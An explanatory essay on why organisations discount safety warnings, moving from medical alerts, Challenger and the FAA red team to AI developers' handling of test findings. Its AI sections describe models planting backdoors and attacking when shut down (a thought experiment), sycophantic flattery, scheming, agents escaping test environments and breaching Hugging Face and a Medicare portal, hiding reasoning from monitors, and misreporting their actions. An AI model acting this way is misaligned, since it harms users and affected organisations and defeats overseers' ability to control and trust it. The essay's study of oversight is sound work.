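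Studies of clinical software show how often busy professionals dismiss warnings. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, seeing the alert and going ahead anyway. Some overrides are appropriate, so a high override rate doesn't by itself show that doctors under-react. Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied more than 157,000 alerts to outpatient prescribers, who overrode about 53% of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of those overrides and judged about 53% appropriate. These figures imply that, by the researchers' standard, prescribers wrongly overrode roughly a quarter of all alerts.

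The number of alerts matters as well as their accuracy. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians became less likely to accept alerts as they received more of them, particularly repeats about the same patient. They found no sign that clinicians tired of a newly introduced alert just because time had passed. This suggests a practical limit on how many findings to report, which matters because red-teamers can nearly always find another failure. If the log deletions are item 37 of 60, and the executive read most of the other items last quarter, the executive may not respond even if the report is accurate.

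### How an anomaly becomes normal

False alarms make people discount the next warning. A real fault that recurs without causing harm can have a similar effect, because each harmless recurrence looks like evidence that the fault is tolerable. The best-known example is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

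The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The designers assumed that hot gas would never damage the rings. In 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that gas had eroded one. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, ran tests and calculations and concluded that the joint could survive worse erosion than they had seen. They also expected the second ring to hold if the first failed. More damage followed on later flights, and each time the engineers extended the range of damage they considered acceptable.

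The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded from the documents that managers had mostly followed the rules, although many people had assumed that they knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule. At each review, reviewers judged the latest damage to be slightly worse than the last and within limits the engineers had already accepted. In her account, schedule and budget pressures shaped what everyone regarded as normal, so nobody had to knowingly take a reckless risk.

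Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, attacked the reasoning behind those reviews. The designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so erosion showed that they didn't understand the joint. The gap between the observed damage and total failure was therefore not a safety margin.

The shuttle's record was also less reassuring than it seemed. All 24 shuttle flights before *Challenger*'s last one had come back. By the formula behind the rule of three, 24 successes in 24 independent flights are compatible with a loss rate as high as about 12%.

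One weakness of Vaughan's account is that people usually apply the label after a disaster. Complex systems constantly produce anomalies, engineers have to accept most of them, and most never hurt anyone. Accepting an anomaly can be ordinary learning if somebody has found the cause. In the log-deletion example, a full disk explains one deletion, so it would be reasonable to stop worrying about deletions on full disks. That explanation doesn't cover the other two deletions. Suppose the rate is 1.5% in this model, 2% in the next and 3% in the one after. Reports that compare each model only with its predecessor would show two small increases, even though the rate had doubled and nobody knew why.

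NASA repeated the pattern with the shuttle *Columbia*. Insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank and struck shuttles on many flights before a piece fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003. The board that investigated the accident explicitly drew the parallel with *Challenger*.

### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected temperatures below freezing on the morning of 28 January. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a teleconference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. The engineers argued that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time, and recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the joint temperature on the coldest earlier flight. On that flight, a year before, some of the worst soot the engineers had seen got past the first ring.

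NASA's managers objected. George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, pointed out that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, and asked whether it wanted him to wait until April. He also argued that cold could not be the whole explanation, because gas had leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C).

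Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had warned most forcefully, could not put a number on the danger. He told the commission he had said only that the cold was "away from goodness" in the existing data.

Thiokol asked for a few minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnie Thompson repeated their objections. When they stopped getting a response, the senior manager present, Jerald Mason, said that the managers had to make a management decision. He told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, who had opposed the launch, now supported it. Thiokol returned to the call and recommended going ahead, and NASA did not ask anyone on the call what new evidence had changed the recommendation.

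Boisjoly and Lund both testified that the burden of proof was reversed the night before the Challenger launch. At an ordinary flight review, a contractor had to show that its equipment was ready to fly, but that night they felt they had to prove it would fail. When evidence is thin, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof. No data existed for a launch that cold, so nobody could prove whether the joint would work, and under the usual burden the launch would have been delayed.

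An executive can shift the burden of proof to the tester with a question that sounds reasonable. Suppose a tester reports two transcripts in which an agent made unexplained deletions, and the executive asks, "Can you show that the agent was hiding something?" She can't show that from two transcripts. Her warning would have a better chance of changing the decision if the executive asked the release team to show that the deletions were harmless.

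### Were the charts to blame?

Edward Tufte, a specialist in displaying data, put much of the blame for the Challenger launch on the engineers' presentation. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he argued that they reached the right conclusion but chose the wrong charts to support it. They sent NASA 13 charts, none of which plotted damage against temperature for every flight. When Tufte drew that chart himself, it showed that the forecast temperature was far colder than at any previous launch, and that damage had been worst on the coldest flights.

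The commission's own figures support part of his case. Rings had been damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose where to divide the flights after the accident. Looking only at the damaged flights hides the pattern, because damage occurred at both 53°F and 75°F. The pattern becomes clear when the 17 undamaged flights, all at 66°F or above, are included.

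Wade Robison, Boisjoly and two colleagues answered Tufte in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002). They argued that the engineers did not have the temperatures needed for his chart that evening. The chart was also faulty, they said, because it mixed the temperature of the rings on past flights with the forecast air temperature, and combined different kinds of damage into one score. Above all, they argued that Tufte had mistaken the engineers' argument for a claim about a statistical trend, when the engineers were explaining a mechanism in which cold slows the rubber and lets gas through before the joint has sealed.

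Boisjoly was defending his own work, but the reply makes a strong case about what the engineers knew and meant. It defends the presentation less convincingly, because a count of undamaged flights would have answered Mulloy's point about the 75°F flight. Clearer charts help most when readers are undecided, and a better chart might still have failed here. NASA's managers had understood that Thiokol was recommending against the launch, and Thiokol reversed that recommendation during a private discussion, although the engineers' data had not changed.

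### Bad news on the way up

The officials with final authority over the launch were not on the call. The commission found that they didn't know about Thiokol's first recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition, and concluded that they would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. The managers who had heard the argument considered it settled at their level.

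People also hold back bad news when they have no decision to defend. In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information*, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser (1970) had students learn that there was either good or bad news for another person who would soon arrive. The students were more likely to pass on which kind it was when the news was good. Rosen and Tesser called this the "MUM effect", for keeping mum about undesirable messages. The students hadn't caused the news and didn't stand to lose by delivering it, so fear of punishment can't explain the whole effect.

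People in organisations can have something to lose by raising concerns. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees from several industries, and 85% recalled feeling unable to raise an important concern with their bosses at least once. Their most common worry was that others would see them negatively. The study was small and relied on memory, but it shows that this kind of silence can be common.

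A warning can weaken as it passes through several people, even if none of them intends to hide anything. Suppose it must pass through a team lead, a head of safety, a committee secretary and a vice-president, and each has an 80% chance of passing it on at full strength. The chance that it reaches the chief executive intact is 0.8^4, or about 41%.

Estimates of danger can differ widely within one organisation. Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Some of that gap may come from softened reports and some from managers' wish to believe in the programme, but the figures alone don't show how much either contributed.

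### The aviation red team

The closest parallel to AI red-teaming comes from airport security. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a small red team to pose as terrorists and try to get weapons and explosives past airport security. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of its leaders, told the 9/11 Commission that the team had breached security up to 90% of the time. He said the FAA ordered the team not to write up some of its results and not to retest airports where it had found especially bad failures.

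The Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal employees, sent Dzakovic's complaint for investigation after the attacks. The inquiry confirmed in 2003 that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the red team and endangered the public, but it did not substantiate his claim that officials had deliberately suppressed the findings. This distinction affects the remedy, because an organisation needs ways around officials who hide results, but if results simply go to people who have no duty to act, it needs to give someone that duty.

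The hijackers may have carried short knives that the rules then allowed on board, so stricter screening for prohibited weapons would not necessarily have stopped them. Even so, a 90% breach rate was a strong warning about the checkpoints and warranted a response regardless of what happened later. The red team had no obvious way to force one. It could demonstrate a weakness repeatedly, but airlines ran the checkpoints, and the FAA had to weigh tighter security against delays and cost.

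### Catching an AI in an escape attempt

In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), Buck Shlegeris, who heads the research organisation Redwood Research, questions whether clear evidence that a model is dangerous would be enough to make its developer act, as some people in AI safety expect. He imagines a company whose AI systems already do most of its research. One of them plants a backdoor in the company's code that would give it unsupervised access to computing power. Engineers find the backdoor and other suspicious actions, and when they try to shut the system down, it attacks the company's internal systems.

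The people who saw such an incident would be alarmed, but Shlegeris doubts that they could persuade the company to stop using the model. The model would be enormously valuable, competitors would be close behind with similar ones, and sceptics would have plenty of room to dispute a single incident. People who already worried about AI would be the most convinced, and their colleagues might discount them for having always expected something like this.

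This thought experiment contains no data, but it shows how the causes seen in weather warnings, shuttle launches and airport security could combine. Earlier false alarms would make the new one easier to dismiss, a history of odd but harmless behaviour would make it look normal, and the account that reached the board might be milder than what the engineers saw. Shlegeris wrote before AI companies had dealt with serious incidents involving their own agents, so later cases can test his prediction.

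A sceptic inside the company might offer several explanations, and each calls for different evidence.

| Sceptic's explanation | Evidence that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| The model made a mistake while doing its assigned task | Whether the suspicious steps helped with that task, and whether they recur when the task no longer gives any reason for them |
| Someone instructed or tricked the model | The complete instructions and material it received, and whether it acts the same way without the suspect parts |
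| It was acting out a story about a rogue AI | Whether the behaviour continues when the setting contains nothing that resembles such a story |
| It was a freak event | The number of comparable runs, and the number in which similar behaviour occurred |
| Retraining has fixed it | Results from new situations that the retraining did not cover |
| The safety team sees what it expects to see | A separate team's reading of the same records, including people who doubted the risk beforehand |
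| It is real, but stopping would cost too much | Estimates of the harm, the cost of restricting the model, and what competitors would do |

Even if the role-play explanation is correct, it doesn't make the model safe.

A model may behave well if it recognises an investigation, so failing to reproduce the attack when rerunning the incident is weaker evidence for the "freak event" explanation than it would be for a faulty machine. A rerun that does reproduce the attack is more informative.

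The last row of the table is a dispute about values and forecasts, which evidence about the model's motives can't resolve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptical executive thought before the incident that there was a 1% chance the model was seriously dangerous, and that the incident is 20 times as likely if it is. The odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, or about 17%. If the harm is again put at $100 million, the expected harm is about $17 million, which justifies a $5 million delay but not stopping the model at a cost of $50 million. The same executive could therefore accept every fact about the incident and still decide not to stop the model.

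Demanding a full stop can therefore be a poor strategy. Cutting the model's permissions while the investigation continues is less disruptive, so it needs less proof.

### Remedies with some evidence

**Stating the probability.** In LeClerc's road-salting task, adding the chance of a freeze to the advice worked better than cutting false alarms. With the aid set at 20%, adding the probability reduced the average expected cost of a decision from about $1,050 to $991, nearly half of the way to the best possible cost of $920. Students who saw the probability also followed the advice more. In the experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, people continued to pay more as the stated probability rose, even after many false alarms, and the probability generally influenced them more than past errors did.

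This remedy has a drawback for unlikely but severe risks, the ones that worry AI evaluators most. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting was worthwhile once the chance of a freeze reached about 17%. Between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast. People can take a low probability as a reason not to act. A report on such a risk should therefore put the threshold for action beside the probability: "We estimate a 9% chance that the model has this tendency. At the costs we were given, delay is worthwhile above 5%."

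People adjust their standards to suit the conclusion they prefer. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked participants to choose a police chief from a man and a woman, one of whom was streetwise and the other well educated. Participants tended to rate whichever strengths the man had as more important for the job. The bias disappeared when they had to commit to their criteria before learning about the candidates. Similarly, an executive who wants to launch could see a 1.5% deletion rate and decide that 2% had always been the sensible limit. Setting the limit before the evaluation could help prevent this.

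Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined a higher-stakes case, large medical trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the trials published before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. That fell to 2 of 25 afterwards, when researchers had to register the main outcome before seeing the results. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

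A fixed limit does little if the person it restrains can also lift it. In July 1985, NASA made the O-ring problem a formal constraint on launches. Mulloy then waived it for every flight that followed, including *Challenger*'s last. A limit can also be set in the wrong place. In LeClerc's table, the 40% threshold cut false alarms sharply but missed 11 of 18 freezes. A company can reduce both problems by recording how it chose the limit and giving someone outside the release team the power to grant exceptions.

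The best evidence on requiring a written response is a randomised trial by Meeker and colleagues (2016) in 47 medical practices. When doctors in one group prescribed antibiotics for illnesses that antibiotics don't treat, the software prompted them to type a justification that would appear in the patient's record, where colleagues might read it. They could still prescribe whatever they liked. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits in this group and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the comparison group. Meeker and colleagues attributed a reduction of about 7 percentage points to the prompt.

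Making a warning harder to override can do harm. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing two dangerously interacting drugs together. Doctors changed their decision after 57% of alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group, but the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed. For AI findings, this favours requiring the executive to respond in writing over blocking a release whenever there is a red rating. The written response should state the finding, the decision and the reason, so that the two unexplained deletions can't be recorded as "rare logging irregularities".

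Written answers can themselves become a formality. The antibiotic trial covered a frequent decision with an accepted standard of good practice, so a colleague could spot a weak excuse. Release decisions are rare, and the people reading a written answer may have no standard to judge it against.

**Protecting dissent.** Committees often appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that a person who really disagreed prompted more original thinking in a group than one playing the role. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that real disagreement was also more effective than staged disagreement at getting groups of employees and managers to look for evidence against their first choice in an investment decision. Both findings suggest that a release committee should hear from the tester who objects instead of asking a supporter of the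 launch to imagine her objections.

These experiments measured how groups think, not whether formal protection for dissenters prevents accidents. The case histories suggest that such protection would have to get the dissent to someone with the authority to stop, while there is still time. Boisjoly could speak freely on the night of the teleconference, but his managers overruled him in a discussion that the final decision-makers never heard about. Dzakovic had a legal channel for his disclosure but used it only after the attacks.

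## What AI developers did when tests or staff raised warnings

AI companies now have short case histories of their own. In some cases the company went ahead despite doubts from its testers or employees, and in others it changed the model or held it back. The evidence ranges from a company's own account of its mistake to anonymous remarks to a reporter, and it rarely covers every step from a finding to a decision.

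### The GPT-4o update that felt "slightly off"

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest published account of an AI company overriding its own testers. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days later, and that same week it published its explanation of how the update came to be released.

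OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial by itself, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores used in training to make some responses more likely than others. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

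Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new version of GPT-4o, which used fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it.

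The company then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The favourable results had little bearing on the fault the testers may have sensed. The offline evaluations didn't measure sycophancy. The A/B test measured whether users liked the answers, and a flattering model may do better on that measure than an honest one, so a good result gave no reason to think the update wasn't sycophantic. The testers' unease was the only evidence OpenAI had on that question.

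The strength of that evidence depends on how often the same testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, which OpenAI's account doesn't include. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers are uneasy about 80% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has about a 31% chance of being faulty, up from 10%. That would justify several more days of testing, though perhaps not scrapping the update. If testers were instead uneasy about 60% of sound updates, the chance would be only about 13%. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year. Records of the testers' impressions of each would help, but five updates are too few to estimate well how often testers are uneasy about faulty or sound ones.

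The testers also gave decision-makers little to check. They described the new version as "slightly off" without naming a harm or a situation in which it would occur. A tester could have given the old and new versions the same ten awkward prompts, such as a user announcing a reckless financial plan, and shown decision-makers the pairs of answers. This might have produced a specific finding, such as "the new version praises plans that the old one questioned".

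OpenAI's launch rules also put the testers at a disadvantage, because a tester worried about the model's personality had no rule to cite. The evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track overall progress than to block a launch.

After the rollout, OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. That night the company tried to reduce the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

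OpenAI then committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to explain the known limitations of even small updates.

This is unusually good evidence, because a company has little reason to invent a story in which it overruled its staff and was wrong. But it omits who made the decision, how many testers were uneasy and how strongly they pressed their concerns. In November 2025, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries gave a similar account in the New York Times, based on interviews with current and former employees. They also reported that people who had the update in the A/B test were more likely to return to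 ChatGPT daily. If so, the test result that favoured launching was also commercially attractive.

### Google's review of Bard

An older dispute is over whether a Google director softened a written warning before decision-makers read it. In April 2023, Nico Grant and Karen Weise reported in the New York Times that two reviewers in Google's Responsible Innovation group had assessed Bard, the company's chatbot response to ChatGPT, and recommended blocking its release. According to two people familiar with the process, the group's director removed that recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Google released Bard as an experiment in March 2023.

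The director denied softening the review. She told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and had added risks and harms. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, it was not the reviewers' job to say whether it should go ahead. Google said it had released Bard only as a limited experiment because of its internal debates.

Both sides therefore agree that the director changed the document but disagree about whether the changes weakened it, and outsiders can't compare the two versions. Even on the director's account, a reader who saw only the edited version might not have learned that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch. A company can easily avoid this kind of dispute by attaching the reviewers' original text to whatever goes to the decision-maker.

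### Apollo's advice about an early Claude Opus 4

After testing an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, either inside or outside the company, because Apollo had found such high rates of scheming and deception. Anthropic quoted this advice in the system card for the finished model.

Anthropic wrote that the results largely matched its own observations. It attributed most of the behaviour to the early version following harmful instructions in its system prompt far too readily, and reported that further training had largely fixed this. It also pointed out that most of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue some goal at any cost, which most customers don't do. Anthropic concluded that the released version was roughly in line with other recent models in these respects.

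Apollo's advice against deploying "Claude Opus 4" concerned a version that Anthropic never released, and it came early enough for Anthropic to retrain the model. A headline that omits this could suggest that Anthropic released a model against its evaluator's advice. There is less outside support for the claim that the retraining worked. Anthropic relied on its own tests and on its analysis of the examples Apollo had shared, and the system card did not include an Apollo assessment of the final version. The claim would be stronger if Apollo had repeated its tests before the launch.

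### Two employees' emails about monitoring

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations.

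A spokesperson replied that OpenAI took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged a need to move faster, and said the company had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing. He didn't directly address the two emails in his reply, which appears in the longer version of the article that DT Next reprinted.

The Times saw the messages, so its account doesn't depend only on memory. But the employees were anonymous, and the newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The word "ignored" in the headline isn't quite accurate, because the executives answered the emails and gave a reason.

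It is harder to say whether their answer was wrong at the time. It looks bad because of the attack on Hugging Face, but the article doesn't give the employees' evidence or show that the monitoring they wanted would have caught the attack. OpenAI later did something similar, which suggests the request was reasonable. In August 2026, after the attack, it expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and tool use, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI estimated that this would take about 20% more computing power for the monitored work. Executives with a launch date to meet may well have balked at an increase like that.

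Outsiders also had trouble getting warnings through. In July, the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI about a way into its systems. OpenAI at first objected to the firm's approach, and its security chief called the effort "pretty sad". He later apologised, and the company paid Hacktron $6,500. In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, reported a flaw through OpenAI's official programme. The report stalled until an analyst at the foundation contacted the security chief and friends at the company, and only then reached the right engineers. Both cases involved ordinary software flaws, not findings about a model's behaviour, but the second shows that an official reporting channel can fail people who have no contacts inside the company.

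### A late notice to Australia

OpenAI was also slow to pass on one of its own findings. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. The agent didn't have the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI said the breach happened during an evaluation and that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

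Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) built a timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of its agents' past runs. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email until a routine check about 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the email.

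The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident and at least 29 more to tell Services Australia, and the news then took 9 days to reach the Prime Minister's office from within the Australian government. Better monitoring might have helped OpenAI record the incident sooner, but its delay in telling Services Australia is harder to excuse because it already knew about the breach.

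The email's wording may have caused part of the last nine days' delay. It described a "security vulnerability" before explaining what the model had read, and the agency's staff began by checking whether the vulnerability was real. An opening such as "our AI agent entered your Medicare statistics portal without permission on 19 June" would have made clear that this was an incident and not a routine tip.

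OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", which suggests staff had been waiting until they knew more. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI's new measures include notifying affected parties immediately and updating them regularly. The company was also reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025 for other breaches. The tabled documents are strong evidence of how the warning moved through the Australian government, but reveal much less about what happened inside OpenAI between 12 August and 10 September.

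### Decisions to hold back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month, after internal tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests, the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays these findings from the Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

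Like the GPT-4o update, the new model had improved in a way users would value. It was less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a task was finished, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Jain said it was difficult to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope.

This time, the concern about behaviour prevailed. That is consistent with the rule OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o update, which allows deception to block a launch. But the concern also came from formal tests instead of a few people's impressions, and the company was under heavy scrutiny over Hugging Face and Australia. Outsiders can't tell whether the rule, the tests or the scrutiny decided the outcome.

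A named executive confirmed OpenAI's decision to shelve the release, which makes the source better than most. However, the press reports give no deception rates or threshold, so readers can't tell how far short the model fell. OpenAI still planned to look for the cause of the problem and keep refining the underlying system. An unreleased model can still do damage, as the agent that broke into the Medicare portal did.

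OpenAI also paused work twice after incidents. In August, it suspended its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI later said it restarted the run on 28 August. It also adopted a rule that a process must stop if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false.

On 20 September, an agent in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had designed to be offline. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the 30-minute rule covered this run, the company missed its own deadline by about two hours. It still acted far faster than in the Medicare case. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most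 capable models until it had added precautions. These pauses are weaker evidence of how the company treats warnings than the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, because executives were responding to something that had already gone wrong.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the release of a new model. It had also put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for another model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said the delay could grow if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

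The press accounts don't identify a particular finding behind Anthropic's delays, so an outsider can't judge whether six weeks was proportionate to the warning.

Public restraint can also benefit a company. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) had already asked in September what the companies stood to gain from their warnings. When Amodei combined news of the delays with proposals for new laws, David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of such rules, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. His remarks appear in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. He was objecting to the proposed laws, and his remarks don't show that the delays were fake or cost nothing.

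### Employees' fears about unreleased models

Six days before Amodei's essay, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, the article reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. The sources said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

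OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

The claims in the Axios report need different kinds of support. The companies could publish the tests to confirm or refute the claim that models hid their reasoning. Stopping training is a recommendation, and the sources disagreed about it. The fear about profits is a prediction about decisions executives had not yet made, so it can't count as a warning they ignored. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that the report includes no response from executives to that allegation.

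It is also unclear how many employees "many" refers to. Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but the two companies employ thousands of people. Some of the sources worked elsewhere, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. An anonymous survey of each company's technical staff would give a much better estimate.

Amodei's essay later supported part of the report by confirming that Anthropic had delayed its work, but the delay doesn't confirm that the company's models can't be released safely. The day after the report, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) covered calls for action from leading Democrats. One of them, Representative Greg Casar, said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. Public testimony could include the dates, test results and names of recipients that anonymous remarks leave out.

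### The cases compared

| Case | Warning and its form | Who received it | Decision | What followed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard, 2023 | Two reviewers' written advice to block the launch | Their director, who edited it | Release as an experiment | Public dispute about the edits | Anonymous sources, with the director's denial |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers' remarks that it felt "slightly off" | OpenAI's launch decision-makers, unnamed | Release | Rollback within days, new launch rules | Detailed company account |
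| Early Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Apollo's advice, based on tests, not to deploy | Anthropic | Retrain | Release of a later version | Company account that quotes the advice |
| OpenAI's test monitoring, 2026 | Two employees' emails | Top executives | Keep to the schedule | Attack on Hugging Face, then more monitoring | Anonymous employees and messages that the Times saw |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | OpenAI's internal record, then an email | OpenAI's security team, then Services Australia | Notify after at least 29 days | Apology, promise of immediate notice | Government documents, but little on OpenAI's reasons |
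| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Test results on deception and scope | OpenAI, with no decision-maker named | Shelve the release | Search for the cause | Named executive, but no figures |
| Anthropic's delays, November 2026 | No specific finding in the press accounts | Unknown | Delay a release and the next pretraining run | Possible further delay | Chief executive's essay |
| Unreleased models, November 2026 | Employees' fears | Colleagues and Axios | No single decision | Calls for action in Congress | More than two dozen unnamed sources |

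These cases don't establish that specific warnings work better than vague ones. Apollo's explicit advice and the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra led to changes, while the "slightly off" warning didn't. But the advice to block Bard was also explicit, if the sources are right, and Google launched it anyway. The companies, years and stakes also differ, so the wording of the warnings may have had little to do with the outcomes.

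### Why these cases can't give a rate of neglect

Someone could sort the cases into good and bad responses and conclude that AI companies neglect about half of the warnings they receive. The problem is that outsiders see only the warnings that become public, and neglected warnings may be much more or much less likely to become public than heeded ones. The relationship is:

public odds of neglect = true odds of neglect × P(public | neglected) / P(public | heeded)

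Two invented companies show how much this matters. Each receives 1,000 warnings over several years.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected warnings | 100 | 400 |
| Neglected warnings that become public | 4 | 4 |
| Heeded warnings | 900 | 600 |
| Heeded warnings that become public | 3 | 3 |

At each of two hypothetical companies, A and B, the public learns of four neglected warnings and three heeded ones, but Company B neglects four times as many warnings as Company A. A neglected warning is 12 times as likely as a heeded one to become public at Company A, but only twice as likely at Company B. Nobody knows this ratio for a real AI company.

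The ratio could even be below 1. An accident makes an earlier neglected warning newsworthy, and a frustrated employee has a reason to contact a reporter. But a neglected warning that leads to no visible harm may never become public, while a company can announce its restraint whenever it likes. Routine successes are probably the least visible, because neither the tester nor the company has much reason to publicise a concern that led to two more days of work and a quiet fix.

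The same difficulty affects comparisons between companies. OpenAI appears in most of these cases, and the New York Times reported that OpenAI's models were involved in the largest known number of "concerning" incidents. That is some evidence that OpenAI has a worse problem than other companies. But OpenAI also searched its old records and wrote publicly about the GPT-4o update, and a company that did neither would have fewer publicly known problems.

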